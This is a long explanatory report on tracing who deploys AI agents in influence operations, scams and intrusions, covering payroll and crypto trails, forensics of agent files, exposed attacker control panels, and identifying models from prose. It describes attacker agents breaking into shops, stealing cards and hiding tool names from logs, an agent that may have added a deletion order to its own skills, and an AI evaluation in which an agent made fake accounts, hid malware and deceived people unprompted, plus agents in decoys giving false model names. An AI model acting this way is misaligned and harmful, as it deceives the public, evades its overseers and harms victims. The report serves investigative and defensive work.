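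Some suppliers handle domains on a much larger scale. The FBI's *Infrastructure Used to Manage Domains Related to Cryptocurrency Investment Fraud Scams* (2025) describes the infrastructure that one company, Funnull Technology, used to manage domains for cryptocurrency investment scams. Two scam sites that depended on Funnull might have had nothing else in common.

Proxy services cause a different problem because a login address may belong to somebody innocent. If a criminal breaks into a family's router and sells access to it, an investigator who traces a persona account's login address will end up at the family's house. The family's internet provider may be able to identify the computer that was controlling the router, which may lead to the proxy seller. The seller might know which customer used the address at a given minute, but many sellers keep no such records or refuse to share them.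 Stolen model access can similarly lead investigators to the victim of the theft.

Account sellers are more promising because they have to deliver something. Suppose a political consultancy and a romance-scam ring each buy 500 accounts from the same seller, much as IntelEye said it bought its accounts. All 1,000 might have similar creation dates, verification numbers and early login addresses because the seller made them together. A platform that compared the accounts' whole histories could mistake them for one network. It should look for when each account's login addresses, devices and language suddenly changed, which is probably when the buyer took over, and compare only the activity after that.

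The earlier history is still useful for finding the seller, who must have sent each buyer a list of usernames and passwords. If investigators obtain the list for one order, they can group those 500 accounts without relying on the agents' behavior.

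## Following the money and the staff

Wages have been among the best evidence of who runs an influence operation, because a payroll belongs to one employer, while a seller of accounts has many customers. Fraud leaves a second money trail, which starts with the victim. AI agents don't earn wages, but using them generates bills, and the proceeds of a scam they run still have to reach someone.

### What a payroll can prove

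The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm, had hundreds of employees and the departments of an ordinary company, including graphics, data analysis, IT and finance. The U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, names twelve people who worked there and gives the approximate date each joined. By July 2016, more than 80 employees were working on the "translator project", which targeted Americans.

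Prosecutors allege that most of the money came from Concord, two related companies that Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled. By September 2016, the monthly budget submitted to Concord exceeded 73 million rubles (about $1.25 million), including around a million rubles in bonuses. Concord sent the money through about fourteen bank accounts in its affiliates' names and labelled it as payment for software support and development.

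The troll farm's bookkeeping contradicted those labels. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018), a complaint against the chief accountant, describes hundreds of budgets, vouchers and payment requests. She often listed the supposedly separate companies on the same paperwork and identified them all as parts of one project. When a payment from an affiliate called Almira failed to arrive in November 2017, she pressed Concord for the money, which would have made little sense if Almira were an independent customer buying software. According to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, she was still billing Concord on the day a grand jury indicted her colleagues, when she requested roughly another 15 million rubles.

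Wage payments are harder to explain away than a shared server because they recur, and the employer, the bank and the employee may each have a record of them. The employee is also a witness who knows the managers' names and may later have a reason to reveal them.

Payroll records can also leak. Meduza's *Translators, psychologists, and inventors* (2018) says the Russian news site Fontanka published a report in 2014 based on the troll farm's accounts, which hacktivists had leaked. The accounts showed about 500 employees and a budget of about $1 million a month. Fontanka's report also put the names of Robert and Maria Bovda online for the first time, and both were among the twelve employees in the 2018 indictment. The budget figures in the leak and the indictment are similar, though they aren't independent if prosecutors also used the leak.

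Ephrem Yalike, a journalist in the Central African Republic, exposed Politology, an influence network that grew out of Prigozhin's organisation and had paid him to write pro-Russian articles. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) reports that three articles at $50 each earned him more than his usual monthly salary. His employers later suspected him of being a mole and threatened his life, so he fled the country and told reporters about his two and a half years of work.

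An anonymous source then sent the newspaper The Continent 76 of the network's internal documents. They include employee lists, staff biographies, expense reports and airline tickets, according to IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026). Reporters identified more than 60 of the network's nearly 100 Russian operatives. One expense report covers 245 carnations for the first anniversary of Prigozhin's death, which suggests that the staff were loyal to him.

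Neither payroll has been traced to the Russian state. The American filings trace the troll farm's money to Concord and Prigozhin. Concord also had government contracts, including for feeding schoolchildren, but these don't show that the state paid for propaganda. Peruchon and colleagues report, based on the internal documents and European security sources, that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, now directs Politology. They had difficulty establishing a financial link because the network seems to handle part of its budget in cash.

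### Staff records in ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation it called Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the fictitious head of a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing NBC News, the operators used ChatGPT to write reports on salaries and on hiring and firing decisions. From these reports, OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the think tank, rather than just working for it or monitoring it.

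Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the operators used the Clark persona to hire, pay and direct researchers. The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research. CNA adds that the local employees interviewed regional experts, and that OpenAI believed these employees did not know they were working for Russians.

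OpenAI had been unable to reach this kind of conclusion about the International Burke Institute. Promotional posts don't show who controls an organisation, since a contractor or an admirer could write them. Decisions to fire people are much better evidence, because they require authority over the staff.

However, a report is only a claim that somebody made a decision, and these operators were unreliable. According to CNA, they asked ChatGPT to help them find incidents they could take credit for. An operator who invents successes might also invent employees and keep their wages. The centre's researchers evidently existed, so an investigator could ask them what they were paid and from which account, then compare their answers with the reports.

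The staff records supported the organisation claim but didn't identify a sponsor. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, such as a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They may have worked for Politology, or they may have been rivals looking for other people's successes to claim. OpenAI couldn't determine which.

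If agents had done the researchers' work, the operators would have had no salaries or dismissals to report.

### From a victim's payment to a cash-out

In a typical investment scam, the victim transfers money to a supposed investment account that belongs to a shell company or a mule, a person who lets others move money through their account. The money then passes through more accounts, often becomes cryptocurrency and moves between wallets, and is then turned back into cash or goods. Banks and large cryptocurrency exchanges usually ask for identity documents, so investigators look for a name wherever the money enters or leaves one of these institutions.

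The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Chen Zhi* (2025) describes this process on a large scale. The indictment accuses Chen, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, of directing at least ten compounds where trafficked workers ran scams. One branch of the alleged scheme used bank accounts in the names of shell companies in Brooklyn and Queens. Between May 2021 and August 2022, it took in more than $18 million from over 250 victims, an average of roughly $70,000 each, and sent the money back to the scammers through a series of other accounts.

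Prince Group also used professional launderers. They took stolen money as bitcoin or as stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies with a price tied to another asset, usually the dollar. They sold these for ordinary currency and used it to buy clean bitcoin. This breaks the trail, because the clean coins come from someone with no connection to the scam. To link the stolen coins to the clean ones, an investigator needs the launderer's records or an informant.

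Anyone can follow the money while it remains on a blockchain, which is a public ledger of transactions. But the ledger shows addresses instead of names, and one wallet can contain thousands of addresses, so investigators start by grouping addresses that seem to have the same owner.

Suppose someone has 0.6 bitcoin at one address and 0.7 at another, and wants to pay 1 bitcoin. The payment has to draw on both addresses, and each requires a signature made with its own private key, the secret code that controls it. The same party therefore probably controls both. The remaining 0.3, less a fee, usually goes to a new address that also belongs to the payer. This address joins the payer's cluster of addresses, and if a later payment draws on both it and a fourth address, the fourth joins too.

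These inferences can be wrong. Some privacy services combine several people's payments into one transaction, which makes strangers look like a single owner. An investigator may also mistake the recipient's address for the payer's change address. An exchange's cluster can contain the coins of millions of customers, so once the money reaches an exchange, only that exchange can identify the depositor.

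Tracing stablecoins requires different methods because most of them run on ledgers where a payment normally draws on a single address. Investigators can look for wallets that send money to the same customer's deposit address at an exchange or get the funds for their transaction fees from the same source.

Chen's associates allegedly split large sums across scores of wallets and then gathered them into fewer. Tracing software can follow a hundred transfers about as easily as ten, so splitting the money hinders investigators less than it might seem. Gathering it can even help them, because a payment that draws on fifty addresses at once suggests that those addresses have one owner.

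Mixing stolen coins with legitimate ones is a harder problem. Prince Group allegedly put newly mined bitcoin into a wallet along with similar amounts from an exchange, at similar intervals, so that all of it seemed to come from mining. If 3 stolen bitcoin enter a wallet, followed by 7 mined ones, and 5 then leave, the number of stolen bitcoin among those 5 depends on the counting rule. It is 1.5 if the theft is shared out in proportion, 3 if the first coins in are the first out, and 5 if any stolen money taints the whole wallet. The ledger doesn't show which rule is right, so investigators have to choose one and state it.

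According to prosecutors, by about 2020 Chen had amassed some 127,271 bitcoin in wallets whose private keys he personally held. In *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, the U.S. Department of Justice valued the bitcoin at about $15 billion in October 2025 and said the U.S. government had custody of it.

Clustering alone could not have linked Chen to those coins, so the case against him also depends on the keys and on records he allegedly kept, including diagrams of the laundering and a ledger of which scams ran on which floors of a compound. The indictment lists 25 addresses but doesn't trace any particular victim's money to them. The charges are unproven, and an American court may not hear them soon. Asia Today reports that China took Chen from Cambodia in January 2026 and formally arrested him about six months later, on suspicion of fraud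 and other offences.

Prince Group also had payrolls, and the ledgers for its online gambling staff included the warning "Employee wages - Please use clean money to pay," presumably to keep wage payments from being traced back to victims. Employing people also exposed the group to theft. In July 2024, Chen's associates were allegedly hunting for a finance employee who had fled with some of the money. A ring that replaces such employees with AI agents has fewer people who could steal from it.

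### Small bills

According to its leaked accounts, the troll farm spent about $2,000 per employee per month, including rent and all other expenses. Agents can cost far less. Model vendors charge by the token, which is a fragment of text. If agents ran 200 persona accounts that each sent 50 messages a day, and each message used 3,000 tokens, they would use 30 million tokens a day. At a hypothetical price of $0.50 per million tokens, that would cost $15 a day, or $450 a month.

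Reported costs for agent-run break-ins are also low. Infobae reports an average of $25.46 per completed scan of a target, based on one attacker's own spending log, and iTnews reports about $50 per successful hack in another campaign. Courting a victim for six weeks is a different task, so these figures can't simply be applied to a romance scam. But a bank is unlikely to find a deployer by looking for unusually large computing bills.

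Even a small bill can identify someone if investigators already have it. All Eyes On Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two monthly invoices for ChatGPT and Claude, each a little over €20. The billing address was a building in central Madrid with tourist apartments. One invoice was in the name of David Denis, a real person who had worked at the French embassy in the Central African Republic. Media linked to Politology had attacked him.

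The email addresses on the invoices were more useful. The researchers compared them with other online accounts and concluded that both addresses belonged to Artur Tevosyan, whom they identify as Politology's coordinator in the country. One address contained a pseudonym he had used as a translator. The researchers also shared the invoices with OpenAI, which linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts that had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic.

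All Eyes On Wagner doesn't explain how it got the invoices, so readers can't rule out tampering. OpenAI's match makes a complete forgery unlikely and confirms what the accounts did. It doesn't show who used them, so the identification of Tevosyan still depends mainly on the email addresses.

Human-run operations also had computing bills. The troll farm's accountant listed domain registrations and proxy servers alongside office rent and rubbish collection in a single budget document for February 2017. A deployer who works alone may never write such a document, so investigators have to reconstruct it from suppliers' records.

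| Purchase | What the supplier may know | How a deployer can avoid a useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Payment card, billing email, usage by day | Run an open-weight model privately, or steal access |
| Server | Who paid, and for which dates | Rent through a reseller |
| Proxies | Who paid, and which addresses they used | Choose a seller that keeps no records |
| Persona accounts | Size of the order, payment, messages about delivery | Have agents register the accounts |
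| Telephone numbers | Who paid, and which verification codes arrived | Rent through an intermediary |

A single bill is weak evidence, since plenty of honest customers rent servers or pay for a model. If the same card was used to pay for the model, the server and 200 telephone numbers, and those numbers match the ones used to verify the persona accounts, the bills together may identify the payer. The link is harder to dismiss as coincidence if the customer's spending on the model triples on the same days that the suspect accounts triple their output. A flat monthly subscription wouldn't show such a pattern.

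### Who ends up with the money

An influence operation can succeed without anyone receiving a payment that investigators could recognise. If a ministry employee sets up agents on the ministry's own computers, the only payment may be an ordinary government salary. A for-hire firm has to collect a fee from its client, but that may be a single transfer labelled "consulting". A fraud, by contrast, has to take money from its victims, and somebody normally wants to spend it. Using agents to write every message in a romance scam does not change where the victim's money goes. The money trail should therefore remain more useful for investigating automated frauds than automated influence operations.

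The deployer can pay for computing with stolen money. A payment from a stolen card leads investigators to another victim. But if a ring pays its hosting company directly with scam proceeds, investigators can follow the victim's money to the company and ask which server it paid for. Prince Group allegedly funded its bitcoin-mining businesses with scam proceeds, and prosecutors quote Chen's boast that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". A ring could also spend its proceeds on agents that find more victims.

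An agent can also control a wallet, since it needs only a private key and software that can sign a payment. Investigators could still cluster the agent's addresses, but the cluster might belong to a program that several people can use. Possession of the key would also prove less. Chen allegedly held his keys himself, but an agent's key might be in a file on a server, where anyone with access could copy it.

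In such a case, the best leads are the first deposit, which somebody had to make before the agent could spend anything, and any purchase that benefits a person. In the Prince Group case, money from one shell company's account allegedly went to an executive's spouse and paid for a Rolex. If money leaves a wallet only to pay for servers and model access, the deployer may be saving the rest for later, or nobody may be collecting it any more.

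Agents might even hire people, which would give investigators wages to trace again. The operators behind Mia Clark managed researchers who didn't know the operators' identities, and an agent could probably do much of the same work by email. The troll farm also recruited and paid Americans to stage political rallies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* says that these Americans didn't know they were dealing with Russians, and that the indictment doesn't accuse any American of knowingly taking part. Investigators should also distinguish knowing from unknowing participants, because a name on a payroll doesn't show that the person knew what the work was for.

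Some claims of ignorance are more credible than others. According to Africa Confidential, some publishers who accepted money to run articles for Politology said they didn't know the money came from the Russian state, though the content was openly pro-Russian. They also had a reason to deny knowing who paid. The researchers in Latin America had less reason to be suspicious, since much of their work was genuine.

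People who never learned who employed them can still provide contracts, messages and bank statements. A bank statement showing who sent their wages may reveal more about the deployer than thousands of posts.

Scams can recruit mules in a similar way, for example with an advertisement for a "payments assistant" who receives transfers at home and forwards them for a commission. If an agent places the advertisement and conducts the interview, the mule may never have spoken to another person in the ring. The mule's name will be on the account that received the victim's money, so the police will probably find the mule first. They should then ask where the mule sent the money and who paid for the advertisement.

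## Examining an agent's exposed or seized files

An agent's files often show what the person paying for it wanted it to do. Bills may identify that person, but they don't show the agent's purpose. A troll farm's managers can give spoken orders and rely on their staff to remember them, but an agent needs written instructions. Its harness also has to store a record of past work, because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next.

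Investigators may get an agent's files when the police seize a deployer's computer, or when a deployer accidentally leaves them open to the internet. The best-documented exposures so far involve agents used for network intrusions and card theft rather than influence operations or romance scams, but the software is much the same.

### What an OpenClaw agent stores

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, the open-source framework behind many Moltbook agents. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and copied the whole disk after each. They then compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had created or changed. They also read the source code to learn where the program stores its data.

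Nearly everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory.

| File or folder | What it holds | What it may reveal about a person |
|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json and its backups | Model, permissions and messaging channels, now and in the past | Which messaging services the deployer used |
| auth-profiles.json | Keys for model vendors | A customer account that the vendor can look up |
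| SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md | The agent's persona and limits | The deployer's aims, and perhaps language |
| USER.md | What the agent has learned about its user | Time zone, projects and preferences |
| MEMORY.md and daily notes | Facts the agent saved for later | Names and earlier requests |
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results and some reasoning | Who gave an instruction, and when |
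| cron/jobs.json and HEARTBEAT.md | Scheduled and recurring tasks | Sometimes a chosen time zone |
| media/inbound | Pictures and voice notes the user sent | A face, a voice or an original file name |

If the deployer gives instructions over Telegram, the transcript stores the sender's display name, username and numerical ID with each message. The name may be false, but investigators can ask Telegram who registered the account. Deleting a conversation doesn't erase this evidence, because OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index.

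### Tracing an action to its origin

Suppose an agent in a romance scam emails a victim to ask for $5,000. The transcript records the email as a tool call, with its recipient and text, and a matching entry shows whether it went through. Entries also include the identifier of the entry they follow, so an examiner can work backwards from the email.

If the examiner finds a Telegram message from the deployer that reads "ask her for five thousand", the deployer ordered the request. If a scheduled task started the agent instead, the examiner has to find out who created the schedule, since an agent can create one itself. If the agent relied on a note in its memory, the examiner looks for the earlier session in which the agent saved the note and checks what led it to do so.

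A message labeled "user" in a transcript can come from another agent. An agent can pass part of its work to a subagent, a temporary helper with its own transcript, where the main agent's instructions appear as "user" messages. An examiner who took the label literally would think a person had given those instructions. OpenClaw's index of sessions may record which session started the subagent.

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into four groups: those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started by itself, and those an examiner can't classify. If the deployer wrote only "get her to invest", the agent derived the $5,000 request from an ambiguous instruction. That classification would probably not help the deployer much in court, since he plainly wanted her money.

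An examiner who has the transcript can therefore often tell whether a person ordered a post, which Zerhoudi and colleagues thought was impossible to tell from the post alone.

### Why the reconstruction stays incomplete

OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the exact text that the model received before each decision, so an examiner has to reassemble it from the transcript, the instructions and the memory files, some of which may have changed since. The transcript records the agent's edits to a file but not changes the deployer made in a text editor. For those, the examiner may have only the time of the file's last change.

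The recorded reasoning is also less useful than it looks. Many vendors return only a summary of a model's reasoning, and Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that models often leave out the cues that shaped an answer. If the reasoning mentions an order from the deployer, the examiner should look for the order itself.

An examiner can't settle the matter by running the agent again, either. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited its recurring checklist, despite their keeping everything they could control the same. Configuration files and folder layouts didn't vary like this. A missing scheduled task is therefore poor evidence that nobody asked for a reminder, and a rerun that behaves differently doesn't show that the original transcript is false.

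Other frameworks may leave much less behind. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with a published study of AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together. That study had recovered neither reasoning nor structured records of tool calls.

### Files that attackers left open

Cairn is an open-source platform that divides a task among several agents, which post their results on a shared board. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, scanned the internet for Cairn control panels that anyone could open. iTnews reports that from about 2 October 2026 he found around two dozen being used maliciously and watched the attackers' agents work. One attacker had stolen card data and another was trying to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

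The most active attacker wrote instructions in Chinese, using fewer than 100 characters to outline some preferred ways of breaking in. Agents then tried more than 1,200 online shops and other commercial sites, and broke into over 100. A Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), adds that NorForge linked 14 panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to this campaign. NorForge's report didn't name the victims, but Reuters identified them from the Cairn records, according to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. Nobody has published the attacker's name.

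The security company Gambit obtained a fuller set of files from a server that another attacker used to manage card theft. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes three programs on the server. Strix looked for weaknesses in shops' websites, Cairn broke in, and an agent called Hermes directed the campaign. Hermes had a Chinese-language identity file titled "SOUL - Red Team Operator" and 121 skills (written guides to particular tasks), 78 of which were for attacks.

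The server also held 1,951 prompts that a person had typed in 260 sessions. Most were short orders or questions in Chinese, such as "read the vulnerability report and start" and "is there anything worth doing here?" The attacker had also reviewed the costs. A captured balance showed $7,005.71 spent in four weeks at OpenRouter, which sells access to many vendors' models and may know who paid. The files described the attacker's habits in detail, but Gambit's report identifies the person only as an "operator".

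Symantec got its evidence with a decoy that posed as an unprotected model server. An attacker who tried to use the decoy as a free model sent it the agent's entire prompt. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the prompt listed about 74 tools and included a "Skynet" mode, in which the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking permission. The agent was meant to steal passwords and databases and to install cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' machines.

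A day later, a second request arrived from a different address with a script that seemed designed to install a miner on security camera servers. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) notes that the decoy didn't run the attacker's tools, so Symantec saw what the agent was supposed to do rather than what it did. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* adds that Symantec's report doesn't say how many attackers were behind the 127,000 requests to the decoy, or how many victims the agent had.

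A prompt can be more specific about its target. Another security company, Zenity, detected three attackers using exposed model servers between March and May. One sent a 140,000-character prompt directing Strix against a French auction site, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). The prompt also included an instruction not to mention the tool's name in any log.

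In a case that Unit 42 investigated, an agent called Hermes exposed the files of the attacker who deployed it. After a command over Telegram, Hermes started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder, so anyone could read the API keys, target lists, command history and session logs. Unit 42 linked the attacker to two aliases, knaithe and KnYuan, and placed the attacker in Zhuhai, China.

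| Case | Language | Targets | Cost of running the models | Known dates | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorForge's most active attacker | Chinese | Over 1,200 sites, mainly online shops in four countries | About $5,000, by Fagerland's estimate | From 25 September 2026 | Unknown |
| Gambit's card thief | Chinese | Hundreds of online retailers | $12,000–18,000, by Gambit's estimate | From July 2026 | Unknown |
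| Symantec's "Skynet" | Unclear | Exposed web systems and model servers | Meant to fall on victims | Two requests a day apart, summer 2026 | Unknown, as is the number of people |
| Unit 42's attacker | Chinese | Over 460, including a Malaysian government body | Unclear | One recovered session from 7 May 2026 | Two aliases and a city |

Unit 42 got further than the others partly because it also had evidence from outside the agent. This included the attacker's activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and a tool there that collected news of security flaws. An agent's files are most likely to reveal the deployer's name when they contain something, such as an alias or an email address, that the deployer also uses in ordinary life.

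The times of the 1,951 typed prompts on Gambit's server could show when its user was awake, if an investigator counts the 260 sessions rather than individual prompts. The dates in the table don't show working hours.

The NorForge and Gambit attackers both wrote in Chinese, attacked online shops and apparently ran Cairn with the same DeepSeek model. NorForge's attacker started on 25 September, three days after Gambit published its report and said it had taken steps to shut down the servers. One person may have moved to new machines, but the similarities are only class evidence, because anyone can download Cairn and use that model. Somebody else might also have read Gambit's report and copied the method. Finding the same API key or Telegram ID on both sets of servers would be much stronger evidence of a single attacker.

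### Who wrote the harmful instruction?

After stealing card data, Gambit's attacker had it deleted from the shops' databases. The instruction to delete it was in one of Hermes' skill files. Хакер's *ИИ-агенты похитили данные 600 000 банковских карт и заразили более 100 сайтов* (2026) reports that several shops lost data and suffered disruption because of the deletion.

CNews' *По приказу на китайском ИИ-агенты похитили 600 тыс. банковских карт* (2026) attributes this instruction to the attacker, but Hermes can write and edit its own skills, so the agent may have added it. An examiner should find the session in which the line first appeared and check whether a person asked for it. If the agent added it on its own, the attacker is still responsible for the theft but may not have asked for the shops' data to be destroyed.

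The ratio of prompts to actions can roughly indicate how closely a person supervised the work. In a breach of Mexican government agencies, Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude open on the internet, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1* gives 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands, or about five commands per prompt. That attacker was much more involved than NorForge's, who could claim not to have known which shops the agents would choose. But fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less responsibility, because a single prompt can authorise many break-ins.

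Prompts can also reveal how much the person knows. Cisco Talos studied files that attackers had left behind and found that novices could make harmful tools with AI but had limited success, while experts achieved far more. The attacker in Gambit's case noticed that some code was in the wrong place on a web page, and so evidently understood some of what the agents were doing.

### Compared with older mistakes

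When people run an operation by hand, a mistake usually exposes a small part of it. Guccifer 2.0's one unprotected login reportedly gave investigators an internet address. Some mistakes reveal more. Beazley Security obtained screenshots of a malware developer's computer, taken while the developer was building a program to steal data, but even these show only moments of the work.

Deployers who rely on agents have fewer chances to make mistakes, but a single mistake may expose months of instructions, conversations and spending. Agents can also make such mistakes themselves, as Hermes did in Unit 42's case. Risky Bulletin's *The mysterious hack of Moldova's healthcare database* reports that Jerry's Store, a forum that sells stolen payment cards, leaked more than 345,000 card numbers because an AI code editor had set up the forum's web server without a login.

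### Could the files be false?

Many of OpenClaw's files are plain text, so anyone with access to the machine can change them. A deployer could plant a Chinese identity file in a few seconds, or ask an agent to invent a year of conversations. If an open control panel lets visitors start tasks as well as read them, a stranger might have added the most incriminating task.

An examiner can compare the transcripts with OpenClaw's runtime logs, which separately record when tools start and stop. If a tool call appears only in the logs, somebody may have removed it from the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when it starts, so this check often covers only a short period.

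Evidence from outside the machine is harder to fake. Sela compared the attacker's files with card-stealing code that was still on shops' websites or in the records of internet scanning services. Gambit accepted some of the agents' claims that it couldn't verify, partly because the ones it could check were accurate. This is reasonable for an interim report, but the easiest claims to check may also have been the most reliable, since visible code on a website shows that the agent got in. An agent that only reported success might have been mistaken.

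None of this proves that the attacker was a Chinese speaker. The attacker might have downloaded the identity file, though almost two thousand short, informal prompts would have been tedious to fake.

### Only the careless appear

Fagerland could find only deployers who used Cairn and left a panel open, and nobody knows how many others protected theirs. Hunt.io, another security company, has described two more campaigns that used AI tools and linked both to suspected Chinese or Chinese-speaking operators. These cases don't show that most such attackers speak Chinese, because Cairn may be especially popular among Chinese speakers, or researchers may follow leads from one Chinese case to the next. iTnews also mentions Russian-speaking extortionists who used an AI coding tool against seven organisations.

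Even careless deployers delete some of their files. Gambit could examine only 48 of the 105 attack projects launched between 10 and 15 September, because the rest were gone. If the attacker had deleted mostly failures, the remaining projects would make the agents look more successful than they were. The attacker Unit 42 investigated had emptied some folders after use and turned off response storage in one tool.

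A well-run state operation might leave no open server, so a lack of exposed files doesn't show that no agents were used, and the deployers investigators can see may not be typical.

### When investigators may look

Many countries make it a crime to access a computer without permission, and the law isn't always clear about a server with no password. Reading a public page is easier to defend than using a key found there. According to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний*, the scanning tool Trufflehog confirmed that 11% of the passwords, keys and other secrets on the exposed Cairn panels were valid. Such tools often check a key by using it on the service that issued it, and the key may belong to a victim.

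Sela writes that Gambit "recovered" the attacker's server. That could mean Gambit downloaded open files, got a copy from the hosting company or broke in, and a court would want to know which. Investigators should record how they reached the files, when they copied them and how they can show the copy hasn't changed since.

Investigators also have to decide how long to watch. Watching longer might reveal a name, but agents may be robbing people in the meantime. In the first Hunt.io case, researchers found 2,431 files in an open folder on a Hong Kong server, including notes in Simplified Chinese, according to Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Hunt.io notified the victims and national response teams, then waited seven days before publishing. If police want the server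 as evidence, investigators should tell them before anyone shuts it down.

Decoys can also collect innocent people's data. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy model server that a third party had offered to the public as a free model. A programmer's agent sent it a real coding session, including file contents.

### The same files in an influence operation or a scam

Suppose investigators find an open server that runs two hundred persona accounts before an election. Its harness would need the accounts' login details, which would be much stronger evidence than similar posts that the accounts belong to one operation. The persona files would show who each account pretended to be, and the brief might include instructions to attack one candidate. The files might also identify a sponsor if the deployer had pasted in a client's email or asked for a progress report addressed to the client.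 If the deployer and sponsor had discussed everything by phone, the files could show the deployer's orders but not the sponsor's.

In a romance scam, the agent's memory files would probably contain notes on each victim's family, savings and worries. The agent would also need a bank account or wallet address to give victims, so investigators could connect the conversations to the money trail. The notes could also help the police warn victims who hadn't yet paid.

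Files from fraud and influence operations may be easier to authenticate than files from an intrusion, because other people hold copies of the agent's work. Investigators can compare the agent's transcripts with posts on a platform or messages on a victim's phone. A forger could copy public posts into a false transcript, but wouldn't normally have the private messages of twenty victims who had never met.

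A safety test provides the closest real example of what such records might show. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, and some of them acted against real people without authorisation. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 created several GitHub accounts, used one to endorse code in which it had hidden malware, and then posted support from another. Its reasoning log showed that it had left a few minutes between the comments to make them look independent.

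The institute said the agents had deceived people without instruction, though an outsider might have taken the fake accounts and careful timing as signs of a human organiser. A deployer on trial could point to a similar log and claim that the agent had invented the whole scheme. The examiner would then have to check the persona files, memory and earlier sessions for an order to create fake accounts or make them look independent.

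## Identifying the model and the software around it

An agent's configuration files list its model and harness, but most investigators never get those files. A platform usually has only posts and logins, and a scam victim has only the messages on a phone. Investigators can sometimes infer the model and harness from this evidence alone. They then know which vendor might hold logs, and they may have a reason to compare two networks.

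### Naming a model from its prose

Different models tend to answer the same question in different words. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's answers and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

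Word choice provided most of the signal for telling the models apart. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". A classifier trained on answers with their words in random order still identified the correct model 88.9% of the time.

Rewriting didn't hide the model well either. Accuracy was 91.4% after another model paraphrased the answers and 91.8% after it translated them into Chinese, but only 58.1% after it summarised them. However, Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text. Investigators seldom know how a deployer has processed a post, so they usually can't train a classifier to match.

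Social media posts are also shorter than most of these answers. Accuracy rose with the length of the text up to about 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), and few comments are that long. An investigator can pool many posts from one account if the same model wrote them all.

The 97.1% also depends on the right model being among the five choices. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. If an investigator's list doesn't include the deployer's model, the classifier will attribute the text to a different one.

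Related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. For two models from different companies, accuracy fell from 96.5% to the same figure, 59.8%, after the researchers trained both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Guessing between those two would give 50%.

The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists confounding among the main threats to this kind of identification. For example, if all of an investigator's DeepSeek samples are about trade policy and all the Claude samples are about cooking, a classifier may learn to recognise the topic instead of the model. Personas could cause the same problem, because an agent told to write like an angry pensioner won't sound much like a chatbot answering ordinary questions. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that the way AI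 personas expressed themselves was very consistent across contexts. That could help investigators group a persona's posts, but the consistency might come from the persona's instructions rather than the model.

### Decoys that make an agent write

Investigators can learn more if they control something the agent wants. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services for agents that break into computers. The researchers could see only what reached the decoys, and had no access to the agent's conversation or machine.

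One decoy posed as a server that held keys and passwords for electrical substations. To get them, an agent had to state which model it used and then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, each at least 80 characters long. The paperwork was meant to make the agent produce prose, though it looked like ordinary company procedure.

In 32% of the runs, the agent gave at least one false model name without being instructed to, usually that of a retired model. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore ignored names on a list of common false names and accepted the first plausible one that remained. This rule identified the model correctly in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given.

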